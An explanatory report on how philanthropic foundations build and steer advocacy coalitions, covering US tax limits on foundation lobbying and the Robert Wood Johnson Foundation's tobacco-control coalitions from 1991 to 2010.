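# Philanthropic foundations as architects of advocacy coalitions

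## Foundations, coalitions and the ways money shapes them

A philanthropic foundation is an organisation that holds a donor's money and gives it away for charitable purposes. Most foundations give only a modest part of their money to campaigns to change law or policy, as the sociologist Edward Walker (2015) notes in *Beyond Channeling and Professionalization*. In a few fields, though, foundation staff have funded campaigns and also chosen the strategy, decided which groups belonged, set up the organisations that ran the work, and sometimes ended it by withdrawing. The best documented American examples include tobacco control, climate policy and same-sex marriage. The pattern also matters in AI safety, the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, because one funder provides a large share of that field's philanthropic money.

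American tax law divides charities into private foundations and public charities. According to the Internal Revenue Service, a private foundation typically has one major source of money, usually a family or a company, and mostly makes grants to others. A public charity usually raises money from many sources, or is an institution such as a church, school or hospital. Most foundations have an endowment, a permanent stock of assets. Because foundations don't depend on dues, fees or contracts, their trustees can change priorities more or less when they like.

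A grant is a gift of money with terms attached. The recipient may spend a general support grant on any part of its work, while a project grant pays for one named piece of it. *Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017) uses "coalition" to mean a collaboration in which separate organisations pool resources for a shared goal. A coalition may last for one march or for decades. In an advocacy coalition, the shared goal is a change in law or policy. Several foundations form a funder collaborative when they pool their money or coordinate their separate grants around one strategy.

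In an invented example, eight groups in a farming state form the Clean Wells Coalition to seek a law limiting nitrate, a fertiliser residue, in well water. The members are two environmental law charities, a research institute, an anglers' federation with 30,000 paying members, a nurses' union, a council of churches, a small farmers' association and a network of rural parents. The campaign costs $2 million a year, including the shared office and the member groups' staff time. The Alder Foundation pays $1 million of this. The anglers and the nurses together contribute $400,000, three smaller foundations give $350,000, and individual donors give the rest.

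### Why a coalition takes a patron's money

If the coalition wins, every household with a well gets cleaner water, including those that never gave a dollar. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that people with a common interest often fail to organise because each of them does better by letting the others pay. This free-rider problem also arises among the coalition's own members. Suppose a statewide opinion poll costs $80,000 and is worth $20,000 to each of the eight groups. Together they value it at twice its price, yet no single group will buy it. They could split the bill at $10,000 each, but a group that holds back its share can still read the results. Alder can get around this problem by paying for the whole poll itself.

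Jack Walker (1983), in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, showed how commonly interest groups rely on outside money to get started. He surveyed national membership associations with an interest in public policy and got usable answers from 564. Of the citizen groups, which anyone may join whatever their job, 89 per cent had needed outside money to start, compared with 34 per cent of groups drawn from profit-making industries. A trade association can begin with a few firms that already know each other and can pay for their own travel, whereas a citizen group needs staff before it can find its members. Citizen groups also continued to depend on outside money after they were founded. In 1980 they drew 36 per cent of their revenue from dues and 43 per cent from outside individuals, foundations, government agencies and other associations.

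Nownes and Neeley put the question to founders in *Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization* (1996), which provides a useful check on Walker. They found that free riding was not a real obstacle for most new groups, because founders and their friends did the early work. Walker's data are consistent with this. Individual gifts were the most common start-up money, received by 68 per cent of the citizen groups founded after 1945, while 39 per cent received foundation grants. Some of those givers were presumably the founders' friends. The case for the importance of foundation money is therefore weaker when a group is starting than later, when it has to pay campaign staff through several legislative sessions.

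### The levers

Alder's staff begin to shape the coalition when they choose whom to fund. They might support the law charities and the research institute, which write good proposals, and turn down the parents' network, which has no accountant. The parents would still be members, but they couldn't spare anyone for a Tuesday morning meeting, and within two years the coalition's public representatives would all be lawyers. In *Foundations of Feminism*, Goss (2007) examined nearly 6,500 foundation grants to study this kind of selection in the American women's movement of the 1960s to 1980s, asking how funders helped decide which claims would be sustained.

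If none of the eight groups can run a statewide campaign, Alder can create one that will. This may be the most powerful way for a funder to shape a coalition, because a new organisation has no members to consult or old habits to change. California's charter schools, which are publicly funded but privately managed, are a well-studied example. In *Philanthropic Foundations as Institutional Entrepreneurs in the California Charter School Field*, Quinn, Tompkins-Stange and Meyerson (2012) describe how a group of foundations promoted a new kind of non-profit, which runs several schools under central control. The foundations helped to establish the model, enforced the standards for judging it and sponsored a new class of professionals to staff it. Central control was a change of direction for charter schools, which had started as an experiment in local authority.

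Alder can also make its grants conditional on groups working together. *Factors that Support Coalition Formation* (2025), a literature scan by the evaluation firm ORS Impact, describes how each group weighs access to money, information and political contacts against lost autonomy and awkward compromises before joining. (The firm used AI tools to find and summarise the studies and then checked them, but the scan still describes a study of Swiss drug policy as Swedish.) A grant makes joining more attractive, but it can't supply the trust that comes from having worked together before. Van Dyke and Amos conclude that loose alliances can tolerate large differences of outlook, while groups that constantly meet and plan together need much more agreement, so Alder may lose the farmers if it insists on weekly meetings and joint sign-off.

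A funder can also change a coalition's goal. The parents want the state to pay for water filters now. Alder's staff think that limiting fertiliser near wells will do more good, and they write that into the grant agreement as its purpose. Within a year, the coalition has stopped demanding filters. Critics call such a shift movement capture, whether or not the funder intended it. Groups can make such shifts without being told to. Van Dyke and Amos describe how the Ogoni people of Nigeria played down their primary goal, indigenous rights and autonomy, and stressed pollution and economic exploitation to win support from Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and Amnesty International. Those were campaigning organisations, not foundations, but a group that needs a richer partner has the same reason to adjust in either case.

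Shared research and messaging are often harmless things for a funder to pay for, but they can crowd out the different reasons that groups have for supporting the same cause. In Alder's poll, voters like the line "safe water for children" best, so all eight groups adopt it. The farmers supported the law because wasted fertiliser costs them money, and now nobody is making that argument to other farmers. Jeffrey Haydu's study of the late nineteenth-century American clean food movement, which Van Dyke and Amos discuss, suggests why this matters. Western farmers in that movement were fighting eastern big business, temperance campaigners thought impure food led to drink, and a consumers' league spoke of women's duty to protect the household. Haydu concluded that this variety of reasons made a wider coalition possible.

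The length of a grant limits what a coalition can attempt. A coalition director who relies on one-year grants spends every autumn on renewals and avoids any fight the coalition might lose before they are settled. With five years of general support, she can lose a vote, keep her staff and try again. Grantmakers for Effective Organizations, an association of funders, puts flexible, long-term funding first among four practices for increasing a grantee's impact.

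Finally, Alder can withdraw its funding. Jack Walker describes what happened when Students for a Democratic Society, the campus movement of the 1960s, lost its main funder. In 1966 it had more than 20,000 dues-paying members, but its main income was a series of grants from the United Auto Workers union. When the union stopped paying, the staff and the central organisation collapsed almost at once. Internal conflict was already breaking the group apart, so the loss of the grants was not the only cause, but the members were not enough to replace the union's support. A funder usually doesn't need to leave, because a director who knows that half the budget could vanish will take the programme officer's hints seriously.

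### Who can object

The political theorist Rob Reich argues in *Boston Review* that this power is troubling because voters and customers can't remove or desert a foundation's trustees as they can a politician or a company. Grantees have a reason to keep quiet, since they want the next grant. Taxpayers also share the cost. Reich cites an estimate that tax subsidies for charitable giving cost the US Treasury $53.7 billion in 2011. If Alder's staff have misjudged the farmers, nobody in the coalition can vote Alder out, though the anglers can vote out their own officers for going along with the mistake.

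Reich still defends foundations, because the same freedom lets them pay for public goods that no majority wants and back experiments that take longer than an election cycle. A few thousand families with bad wells may never matter to a governor, but Alder can support them for ten years. One reply, *Money, Power, and Constraint*, calls his view of accountability too formalistic, because informal pressures restrain foundations much as they restrain federal judges. Another, *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, argues that these two virtues only somewhat mitigate the harm of a plutocratic institution. The informal pressures are real, but most of those Edward Walker lists come from donors, other foundations and the state, not from people like the rural families with bad wells.

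Scholars of social movements hold several views of what foundation money does, most of which Edward Walker reviews. One school holds that foundations channel movements by favouring moderate groups, to protect the standing of the elite they belong to. A second holds that moderation can arise without this motive, because groups need money to survive, grants require reports and managers, and groups become more moderate as they professionalise. Herbert Haines reversed the causation, arguing from the civil rights movement that confrontational protest by radicals helped bring foundation money to the moderates. Tim Bartley's work on forest certification describes foundations as building whole new fields, in which protest and market schemes sometimes reinforced each other. Jack Walker thought that patrons largely determine which interests get organised. Edward Walker himself sees foundations as strategic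 players with their own pressures and interests, which need not weaken a movement.

### Breadth and durability

Coalition breadth is the range of constituencies working for a common demand, each with its own interests and members. Counting the groups on a letterhead overstates it. Clean Wells lists eight, but the law charities and the research institute have no members and draw on much the same donors. The anglers, nurses, churches, farmers and parents all have members who can overrule their leaders, but of these only the anglers and nurses also bring their own money. An observer should ask whom each group represents, whether it had members before the first grant, and how much of its income comes from the coalition's main funder. A group that would close if Alder withdrew adds little breadth.

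Whether diverse coalitions are more successful is less settled than organisers tend to assume. In *Power to the Partners*, Dwidar (2025) followed more than 1,700 coalitions working for social and economic justice in American national politics. She found that coalitions were more successful when their members had diverse backgrounds and specialities and their structures let them learn and adapt. She reports that earlier research was split, with several studies finding no link between coalition work and policy results, or even an inverse one. Her findings don't directly contradict those studies, because much of the earlier research tested whether coalitions help at all, while she examined which kinds do. Her result also comes from groups that are short of lobbyists and lawyers, which have more to gain from partners than a rich trade association does.

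A coalition is durable if it and its gains survive the loss of a funder, a defeat or a victory. The best counts of surviving coalitions come from local groups that run programmes against drug use and similar problems among young people. Feinberg, Bontempo and Greenberg (2008), in *Predictors and Level of Sustainability of Community Prevention Coalitions*, tracked 110 of them in Pennsylvania. Ninety per cent continued after the first three-year grant, and about two thirds were still running four years after it ended, but many had found new funding at least equal to the original grant. *Reframing Substance Misuse Prevention* (2026), a review of the federal prevention effort, cites another evaluation in which most coalitions stayed active shortly after outside support ended, but many lost funding, paid staff and programmes.

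These coalitions deliver services, so their survival rates may not apply to groups that lobby. It is probably still fairer to check after four or five years, since nearly all coalitions look durable in the first year after a funder leaves. Survival is also the wrong test for advocacy, because a coalition may win and sensibly disband. A law can also stay on the books after its supporters have gone but not be enforced. ORS Impact cites a coalition that used a flood to win a policy change, which was then weakly implemented. A review five years after Alder's last cheque would check whether the nitrate limit is still law, whether inspectors test the wells, and whether the anglers and the farmers still talk to each other.

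### Questions for every case

- Who first proposed the goal, and did it change once the money arrived?
- How much of the budget came from the largest funder, for how long and on what terms?
- Which levers did the funder pull, and which did it leave alone?
- Which member groups had people and income of their own before the first grant?
- Who was in a position to tell the funder that it was wrong, and did anyone?
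- What remained four or five years after the money ended?
- How much of the result would probably have come about without the funder?

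## What American tax law lets a foundation pay for

The Alder Foundation could lawfully pay for every water test and opinion poll that the Clean Wells Coalition wants, but it would owe federal tax on the cost of a radio advertisement asking listeners to call their state senator about the nitrate bill. Congress set this rule in the Tax Reform Act of 1969, and it still affects which parts of a coalition a foundation can build and which need other funders.

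### The Ford grants and the 1969 Act

Most of the Act dealt with financial abuse. From 1961, Texas congressman Wright Patman campaigned against wealthy families who used foundations to escape tax. A Treasury study in 1965 cleared most foundations of wrongdoing but confirmed some of his complaints, and Congress later built the Act around the study's proposals. The limits on foundations' political work came late. Troyer, who worked on the law at the Treasury, recalls in *The 1969 Private Foundation Law* (2000) that few people expected them before the House Ways and Means Committee began its hearings.

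At those hearings, members questioned McGeorge Bundy, the president of the Ford Foundation, about several grants. Ford had given more than $130,000 in travel and study awards to eight former aides of the murdered senator Robert Kennedy, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *From Populist Crusade to Comprehensive Regulation*. These looked too much like political favours, and Congress responded by limiting grants to individuals. In 1967 Ford had also given the Congress of Racial Equality $175,000 for work in Cleveland, according to the Capital Research Center's *The Ford Foundation, the 1967 Cleveland Mayoral Election* (2021), which cites Ford's annual report. Part of the money paid for registering voters in heavily Black areas while Carl Stokes was running a close race for mayor, and many people thought the drive had won him the election. That grant led to special rules on voter registration.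 Troyer thinks the limits on lobbying were partly a response to Ford's grants in Ocean Hill-Brownsville, where New Yorkers were fighting over local control of schools.

Foundations other than Ford also provoked Congress. Congressman John Rooney complained that an election opponent would speak at a church and then hand the minister a cheque from the opponent's own foundation. Troyer warns against blaming Bundy alone, because the committee's distrust went back at least to 1963 and foundation witnesses kept denying that anything was seriously wrong. The Senate voted down a proposal to limit foundations' tax exemption to 40 years, and Nixon signed the Act on 30 December 1969.

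A foundation may earmark money for a voter registration drive only if the group running it is nonpartisan, works in at least five states and across more than one election period, and gets no more than 25 per cent of its support from any one tax-exempt organisation. The Voter Education Project, which paid for registration drives across the South, shrank after the Tax Reform Act of 1969 and closed in 1992. *Slowing the Fall*, an exhibit by the AUC Woodruff Library, describes the Act as one of the most effective blows against the Voting Rights Act. The registration rules did grow out of anger at a drive among Black voters, but so much of the Act concerned family companies and hoarded income that it is hard to believe Congress passed it mainly to weaken voting rights.

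### What counts as lobbying

Section 4945 of the tax code limits foundations' political spending by taxing it rather than prohibiting it, though few trustees would see much difference. Under the U.S. Code's *Taxes on taxable expenditures* (2018), a foundation that pays for lobbying owes 20 per cent of the amount. A manager who knowingly agreed to it owes another 5 per cent, up to $10,000. If the foundation doesn't then correct the mistake, chiefly by recovering what money it can, it owes a further 100 per cent. A $100,000 radio campaign would cost Alder $20,000 in tax straight away and another $100,000 if it did nothing.

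The definition of lobbying is narrower than most people would guess. Treasury set it out in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*. A communication is direct lobbying if it goes to a legislator, a legislator's staff or an official who helps shape legislation, and if it refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. Grassroots lobbying addresses the public. It must meet the same two conditions about legislation and also include a call to action, such as telling readers to contact a legislator, printing a legislator's telephone number, supplying a petition or naming the legislators who are undecided.

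A newsletter can therefore praise a pending bill and urge the legislature to pass it without meeting the definition, provided it goes no further. Some paid mass-media advertisements about highly publicised bills face a stricter test. In a ballot initiative, the voters count as the legislature, so an appeal to vote yes is direct lobbying. Rules made by government agencies don't count as legislation, so if the nitrate law passes, Clean Wells can send the state environment agency a complete draft of the testing rules, at Alder's expense, without lobbying.

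Several exceptions let foundations pay for more. The most useful covers nonpartisan analysis, study or research, with "nonpartisan" defined fairly broadly. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), a study may conclude that a pesticide is extremely harmful and that the Senate should pass a bill banning it, as long as it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinions. It may also name undecided senators, but it loses the exception if it ends by telling readers to write to them. The researchers also can't aim the results only at people on one side of the issue. In one of the regulation's examples, a foundation pays for two television programmes on pesticides, and it counts as lobbying because the foundation shows the one in favour of restrictions at 8 p.m. on a Thursday and the one against at 7 a.m. on a Sunday.

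A foundation may also give technical advice to a legislative body that asks for it in writing. The request has to come from the whole body or a committee, so a letter from one senator isn't enough. If the body or committee asks for opinions, the foundation may give those too. Finally, a foundation may lobby in self-defence on its own existence, powers, tax exemption or the deductibility of gifts to it. Alder could lobby against a bill to abolish foundations, but not against a cut in the state's water-testing budget, even if the cut would ruin a programme it had paid for.

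### How a foundation can fund a charity that lobbies

Public charities may lobby within limits, and foundations may support charities that do. The regulations give foundations two safe harbours, which are conditions that guarantee a foundation will not owe the tax.

One is the general support grant, which a charity can spend as it likes. Suppose Alder gives an environmental law charity $300,000 this way, and the charity spends it on lobbying for the nitrate bill. Alder owes no tax, even if the charity had mentioned beforehand that it lobbies. But Alder must not earmark the grant for lobbying, and a spoken understanding counts as earmarking. According to the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, Alder can stay protected even if the charity later lobbies so much that it loses its tax exemption, provided Alder meets some further conditions.

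The other safe harbour covers grants to a named project. According to the IRS's *Specific project grants*, a grant qualifies if it is not earmarked for lobbying and the foundation's total grants for that project in that year do not exceed the part of the project's budget that isn't for lobbying. If a project costs $1 million, including $200,000 for lobbying, a foundation may give up to $800,000. If it gives the full $1 million, the extra $200,000 is a taxable expenditure and the initial tax is $40,000.

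The cap applies to each foundation separately, so two foundations could give this project $500,000 each and cover its whole budget, including lobbying, without either owing tax. A single foundation funding the whole project would not have this advantage.

A foundation may rely on the charity's own budget unless it has reason to doubt it. In one example from the Code of Federal Regulations, a charity with a $100,000 yearly project says it will spend half on lobbying, and a foundation agrees to pay $40,000 a year. In the first year, the charity spends $90,000 on lobbying. The foundation's first payment is not taxable, because it had no reason to suspect this would happen. If the foundation learns of the extra lobbying but makes the second $40,000 payment anyway, and the charity again spends $90,000 on lobbying, $30,000 of that payment is taxable.

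The Alliance for Justice's *Project Grant Rule* (2023) explains that a project grant doesn't have to forbid lobbying, though many people believe it does. It also says that general support can't go to a fiscally sponsored project, one that operates under a charity's legal status. If Clean Wells is a project inside one of its law charities, Alder has to use a project grant and stay within the cap, however much it trusts the staff.

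Under these rules, Alder can choose the member groups, commission the polls and write the goal into its grants. But if it directs a charity to spend $20,000 of its grant on hiring a particular person to lobby, that $20,000 is taxable. A foundation can fund the most lobbying by giving up control over how the grantee uses the money, but an ambitious programme officer would want to keep that control.

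### How much the charity itself may spend

Public charities have their own limit: by default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of their work. The phrase is vague enough to frighten cautious boards. A charity that exceeds this limit can lose its tax exemption and owe a tax of 5 per cent of its lobbying spending for that year, according to the IRS.

Most charities can swap this test for a numerical one by filing a short form, known as the 501(h) election. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out the scale, which runs on the charity's yearly spending for its exempt purposes. A charity that spends $2 million works out its ceiling like this:

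| Part of yearly spending | Share allowed for lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Last $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| Total: $2 million | | $250,000 |

A charity may spend no more than a quarter of its lobbying ceiling on grassroots lobbying, or $62,500 if the ceiling is $250,000. A charity that overspends pays a tax of 25 per cent on the excess, and one that overspends heavily over four years may lose its tax exemption. The ceiling stops rising at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year. Congress set that cap in 1976 without tying it to inflation, and *Lobbying* (2026), a guide from the law firm Venable, still gives the same figure.

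Because the percentages fall as a charity grows, the scale favours coalitions of smaller groups. Eight independent charities that each have a $2 million budget may together spend $2 million on lobbying, while a single charity with the same combined budget of $16 million may spend only $950,000. A large charity can't raise its limit by splitting up, because the U.S. Code treats affiliated charities as one when a single board or charter controls their positions on legislation.

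The scale also favors groups with real members. When a charity urges its own members to write to their legislators, the cost counts as direct lobbying, so the charity can spend up to its full lobbying limit on it. The same appeal to the general public is grassroots lobbying and falls under a smaller limit. If the anglers' federation in Clean Wells is a charity, its 30,000 members are an advantage under tax law as well as in politics. The law charities, which have no members, would reach the grassroots limit much sooner.

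### Affiliates and living donors

A charity that wants to lobby beyond its ceiling often sets up an affiliate under section 501(c)(4), which may lobby without limit and do some election work. Gifts to the affiliate aren't tax-deductible. The two can share a name, an office and even staff, as long as each pays its share of the costs and keeps separate accounts. Typically the charity publishes the research and the affiliate uses it to lobby legislators. If the charity passes deductible gifts to the affiliate for lobbying, that money still counts against the charity's own ceiling.

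Private foundations rarely fund these affiliates directly. Neither safe harbour applies, since both cover only grants to public charities. The foundation must also exercise what the tax code calls expenditure responsibility, which means making sure the grantee spends the money only on the agreed purpose, collecting full reports and reporting in detail to the IRS. Even then, the affiliate can't use the grant for lobbying, the reason for having an affiliate, without exposing the foundation to tax.

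Section 4945 doesn't apply to a living donor's personal money. A donor can give to a 501(c)(4) and ask it to lobby on a particular bill, and the main cost is the lost tax deduction. She can also give to political committees, including those now fighting over AI policy. Some very rich donors give through a limited liability company (LLC), an ordinary business without tax exemption, which can pay for charities, lobbying and investments from the same office. The trustees of an endowed foundation don't have this option, because the donor took the deduction when the money went in and the trustees can't turn it back into private money. Atlantic Philanthropies was unusual because its legal home in Bermuda gave it more freedom to pay for advocacy.

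A coalition that depends on American foundations therefore tends to have plenty of money for research and little for lobbying. If the foundations behind Clean Wells restrict all of their $1.35 million to studies, polls and policy staff, only $650,000 of the $2 million budget is left for lobbying. The anglers and the nurses supply $400,000 of that, which is a fifth of the whole budget but about three fifths of the money available for lobbying. If Alder had recruited only groups that depend on grants, the coalition would have excellent reports but almost no money to lobby with. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation dealt with this problem by having its state tobacco coalitions raise matching funds, which could pay for lobbying.

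The law accounts for only part of the shortage. The rest comes from foundations' own caution, as when they ban lobbying in grant agreements that don't need the ban. Alder could ease the shortage now by converting some of its restricted grants to public charities into general support.

### Pressure on funders in 2025 and 2026

Congress considered higher taxes and tighter rules for foundations in 2025 but left the law mostly unchanged. In May the House passed a bill that would have raised the 1969 tax on foundations' investment income from 1.39 per cent to as much as 10 per cent for the largest foundations. The Senate removed the increase, and the law that President Trump signed in July kept the old rate. An earlier draft would have let the Treasury revoke the tax exemption of charities it deemed to support terrorism, but Republicans dropped that provision before the full House voted. The lobbying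 rules in section 4945 didn't change either. A version of the U.S. Code current to mid-2026 shows no amendment to that section since 2014.

The stronger pressure came from the executive branch. On 25 September 2025, two weeks after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Trump signed the White House memorandum *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025). He told FBI-led terrorism task forces to coordinate a national strategy to investigate, prosecute and disrupt those behind political violence and intimidation. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Presidential Memorandum on Countering Domestic Terrorism* (2025), noted the memorandum's particular focus on non-profits and financial networks. Good Morning America (2025) reported that Trump said the order was aimed at "anarchists" on the left and the groups he said funded them.

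The Council on Foundations' *Presidential Memorandum* explains that the attorney general may also recommend groups for designation as domestic terrorist organisations. On 4 December 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi sent federal prosecutors and law enforcement agencies guidance on carrying out the policy. None of this changed what a foundation may lawfully fund, including research on nitrate. But trustees now have to consider whether a grantee's protest might lead to an investigation of the foundation itself.

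Giving personal money doesn't remove that risk. In June 2026, *China-based Marxist funding activism now under DOJ investigation* (Crozier, 2026) reported that a grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides whether to bring federal charges, was investigating Neville Roy Singham, a former technology executive who funds left-wing activism in the United States. The report relied on one unnamed source. The administration has also failed in many of its attempts to investigate people. *Judges and Grand Juries Reject Trump's Efforts to Investigate* (Schulkin, Goodman and Khan, 2026) lists subpoenas, search warrants and indictments that judges or grand juries turned down. Unlike a large foundation, a network of rural parents without an accountant probably can't afford the lawyers to fight a subpoena, and a nervous funder may drop the network long before any investigator calls.

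## The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and state tobacco coalitions, 1991 to 2010

When Steven Schroeder became president of the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation in 1990, it was a large health foundation with little experience in tobacco control. He made smoking one of its main targets, along with alcohol and drugs, as Philanthropy Roundtable's *Taking on the Top Cause of Preventable Death* recounts. Between 1991 and 2009 the foundation spent nearly $700 million on tobacco control, much of it on coalitions that campaigned for new laws.

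The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation joined an existing movement. Nonsmokers' rights groups, which relied mostly on donations from concerned citizens, had been working with the big health charities since the 1970s. By 1992 more than 500 towns and cities had passed ordinances to protect nonsmokers, according to Bridgespan (2017), a non-profit consultancy.

The foundation began by funding research, and in January 1992 its trustees approved $5 million for studies of taxes, advertising limits and other policies. Most tobacco researchers at the time were studying patterns of use and cancer rates. One early grant went to the economist Frank Chaloupka, who showed that higher prices reduced smoking among teenagers and young adults. John Slade, a physician, searched court papers and industry documents for evidence that tobacco met the legal definition of a drug, and the Food and Drug Administration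 (FDA) cited his work when it moved to regulate nicotine in 1996. This account comes from Open Philanthropy's *BJS Tobacco Report 7/2013* (2013), a draft by the historian Benjamin Soskis that reviews the foundation's own evaluations programme by programme.

### How SmokeLess States worked

In 1993 the trustees authorised $10 million for the SmokeLess States programme, and coalitions in 19 states received the first grants a year later. The foundation's staff wanted coalitions that the tobacco industry could not easily influence. Many were based at the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association or the American Lung Association, and a national office at the American Medical Association oversaw them. In all, the programme supported 48 statewide coalitions, plus one in Washington, D.C., and one in Tucson, Arizona.

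Two federal programmes were paying for similar work. According to Sparks's *Advocacy as a Tobacco Control Strategy*, the National Cancer Institute's ASSIST programme funded health departments in 17 states from 1991, while IMPACT covered the other 33. Only SmokeLess States put the lead agency outside the health department. This became an advantage when the tobacco industry attacked ASSIST. The industry burdened health departments with freedom-of-information requests, threatened to sue individual employees, and in 1994 got Congress to ban the use of federal funds to lobby state and local governments. Charities were less vulnerable to these tactics than civil servants, although the industry also accused the foundation's Colorado coalition of lobbying in the programme's first year.

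The early coalitions combined education, treatment and politics. West Virginia's coalition, for example, trained teenagers to campaign against smoking among their friends. In 1996 the foundation's board told the coalitions to work on state and local legislation, and in 2000 it limited the program to that work. *SmokeLess States*, a notice for a public health conference, describes the terms of this last phase. The foundation offered up to $44 million, mostly in grants of $500,000 to $1.5 million for up to three years, and coalitions could compete for another $8 million from a special opportunities fund. The coalitions had to pursue smoke-free restaurants and workplaces, higher tobacco taxes, and insurance coverage for help with quitting.

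Most of the coalitions' goals required new laws, and the foundation could not pay anyone to lobby for them. It therefore had the coalitions raise matching money that they could spend on lobbying. A foundation grant might pay for a director, a poll and a report on teenage smoking, while the matching money paid for a lobbyist. Sparks records that the foundation first encouraged coalitions to raise this money and eventually required it. Unlike general support, this arrangement let the foundation keep its say over what the coalitions worked on.

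The matching-funds requirement probably also affected who led the coalitions. The cancer, heart and lung charities had donors to draw on, while tribal health projects and groups from poor neighbourhoods usually did not. This may help explain why the foundation later started a separate programme for such groups.

Accounts of the programme's total cost differ. According to the foundation's closing report, the trustees authorised about $88 million over 11 years. In *The SmokeLess States Program* (2005), Gerlach and Larkin, who worked at the foundation, give $99 million authorised since 1992. An assessment commissioned by the foundation puts the total at $104 million. The two lower figures both count money authorised, so the gap between them isn't simply the difference between money authorised and money spent. The accounts may include different related grants, such as those for evaluation, but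 that is a guess.

### A national centre built by a funder

In January 1996 the foundation authorised $20 million to start the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, now called the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Joe Marx, the foundation's spokesman, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tobacco Road Block* (2005) that the movement had no well-financed central source of communications, advocacy and policy research. He compared campaigners to "Afghan rebels shooting darts at Russian tanks". Grants of $50 million and $14 million followed. Soskis puts the total at $95 million, but the three grants he lists add up to $84 million. For five years the foundation supplied about $10 million of the Campaign's $15 million annual budget, which covered everything except lobbying. The Campaign's president said that if a state was debating a tax rise, his staff could estimate within an hour how many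 fewer children would start smoking.

The Center's part in the 1997 settlement talks made it unpopular with much of the movement. Its vice-president joined negotiations between state attorneys general and the tobacco companies, by many accounts as the White House's representative, while many campaigners opposed any deal with the industry. The agreement failed in the Senate, and the companies and the states reached a weaker one in 1998. Soskis writes that most of the movement saw the 1998 agreement as a major disappointment. The Center's critics had no vote in the organisation, which one foundation had created and largely funded.

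### Counting laws and lives

By the time SmokeLess States ended in June 2004, 35 of its states had raised their cigarette taxes, by an average of 51.3 cents a pack. Seven states had banned smoking in all workplaces, including restaurants and bars. Eight coalitions had blocked bills that would have stopped towns from passing stricter rules than the state's.

Nearly every state had a coalition at some point, though, so there are almost no states without one to compare them with. Voters in two of the seven smoke-free states, California and Massachusetts, had approved cigarette taxes to help pay for state tobacco programmes before the foundation made its first coalition grant.

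From 2001, the foundation paid for a more careful count of tobacco bills. *Tracking Tobacco Legislation* (Tworek, Sandoval and Chaloupka, 2010) describes how researchers collected 4,754 tobacco-related bills from the 2002 and 2003 sessions of all 50 state legislatures and sorted them into 14 categories. To test the method, five people separately coded 520 versions of bills. They agreed 97.5 per cent of the time and scored 0.83 out of 1 on kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by chance. The states enacted 1,213 of the bills, which the paper gives as 21.6 per cent, although the counts work out at 25.5. Legislatures passed 22.5 per cent of the tax bills and 14 per cent of the smoke-free air bills. Because a smoke-free bill could weaken an existing rule, the researchers coded the tax, smoke-free and Medicaid bills a second time according to what each would do.

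Chaloupka's wider evaluation found that states with more support for their coalitions had more tobacco legislation, stricter smoke-free laws, higher taxes and lower cigarette consumption. These correlations may partly reflect how grants were awarded, since the coalitions competed for them and a sensible foundation would favour states where the politics already looked promising.

The estimates of lives saved by the new laws come from *The Impact of Tax and Smoke-Free Air Policy Changes* (Chaloupka, Levy and Huang, 2011), which used a simulation called SimSmoke. The model starts with the American population of 1993, divided by age into smokers, former smokers and people who have never smoked. Each year some people start, quit, relapse or die, at rates based on surveys and earlier research. In the model, a 10 per cent price rise cuts smoking rates by 6 per cent among under-18s but by only 1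 per cent among people aged 35 and over. A complete ban in workplaces, restaurants and bars cuts them by 10 per cent.

The researchers compared a run using the policies that governments adopted up to mid-2009 with one in which nothing changed after January 1993:

| Policy changes included | Fewer smokers in 2010 | Deaths averted by 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| State smoke-free laws | 1.69 million | 18,937 |
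| State and federal tax rises | 2.42 million | 16,714 |
| Smoke-free laws and tax rises | 3.97 million | 39,183 |
| The same, plus the price rise after the 1998 settlement | 5.33 million | 60,451 |

By 2063, the full set of changes would reduce the number of smokers by 12 million and prevent 2.1 million deaths. The researchers think these estimates are too low because they leave out local laws, advertising campaigns and help with quitting.

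The model can't show who got the laws passed, and Chaloupka and colleagues state that nobody can credit a share of the change to any one programme. More than a third of the deaths averted by 2010 depend on the settlement, after which wholesale prices rose by 45 cents a pack. The totals also include the effects of tax rises up to five years after SmokeLess States closed. One of these was a federal increase of about 62 cents in 2009, which Congress used to expand children's health insurance.

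In *RWJF and Tobacco Policy Research* (Chaloupka, 2009), Chaloupka listed work the foundation had supported since 1993. It had paid for his research on cigarette prices, for coalitions that campaigned for higher taxes, and for his evaluation of those coalitions. His finding that higher prices reduce tobacco use is reliable enough, since well over 100 studies have found the same. But an evaluator without this history of foundation funding would have been a better choice to judge the coalitions.

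### Who deserves the credit

In 2009 the foundation hired the Center for Public Program Evaluation to assess its tobacco work independently. George Grob, a former deputy inspector general of the federal health department, led the assessment, and two outside experts reviewed the drafts. The assessors interviewed more than 50 staff members, grantees and collaborators, and tried to model the foundation's share of the results. According to the foundation's website, they found no way to allocate a fair share to any one funder, so they judged what the partners had done together.

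The assessors' 2011 report compared dividing the credit to declaring how much of a winning football team's score belongs to the coach. The assessors couldn't match particular state laws to foundation money, though the overall growth in state laws did correlate with the total level of grants. They nevertheless divided the foundation's $700 million by the years of life saved to get a cost of $29 per year of life saved. That figure makes sense as a cost only if nobody else's money contributed.

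Soskis accepts that the laws improved health, but objects that the evaluations assert, without showing how, that the coalitions helped to win them. The evaluations credit Montana's coalition, for example, with contributing to a smoking ordinance in Helena and to a rise in the state tax from 18 to 70 cents, but do not explain how large its part was. Soskis found plenty of praise from leaders of other advocacy groups but very little testimony from inside government. General histories of the tobacco fight barely mentioned the foundation.

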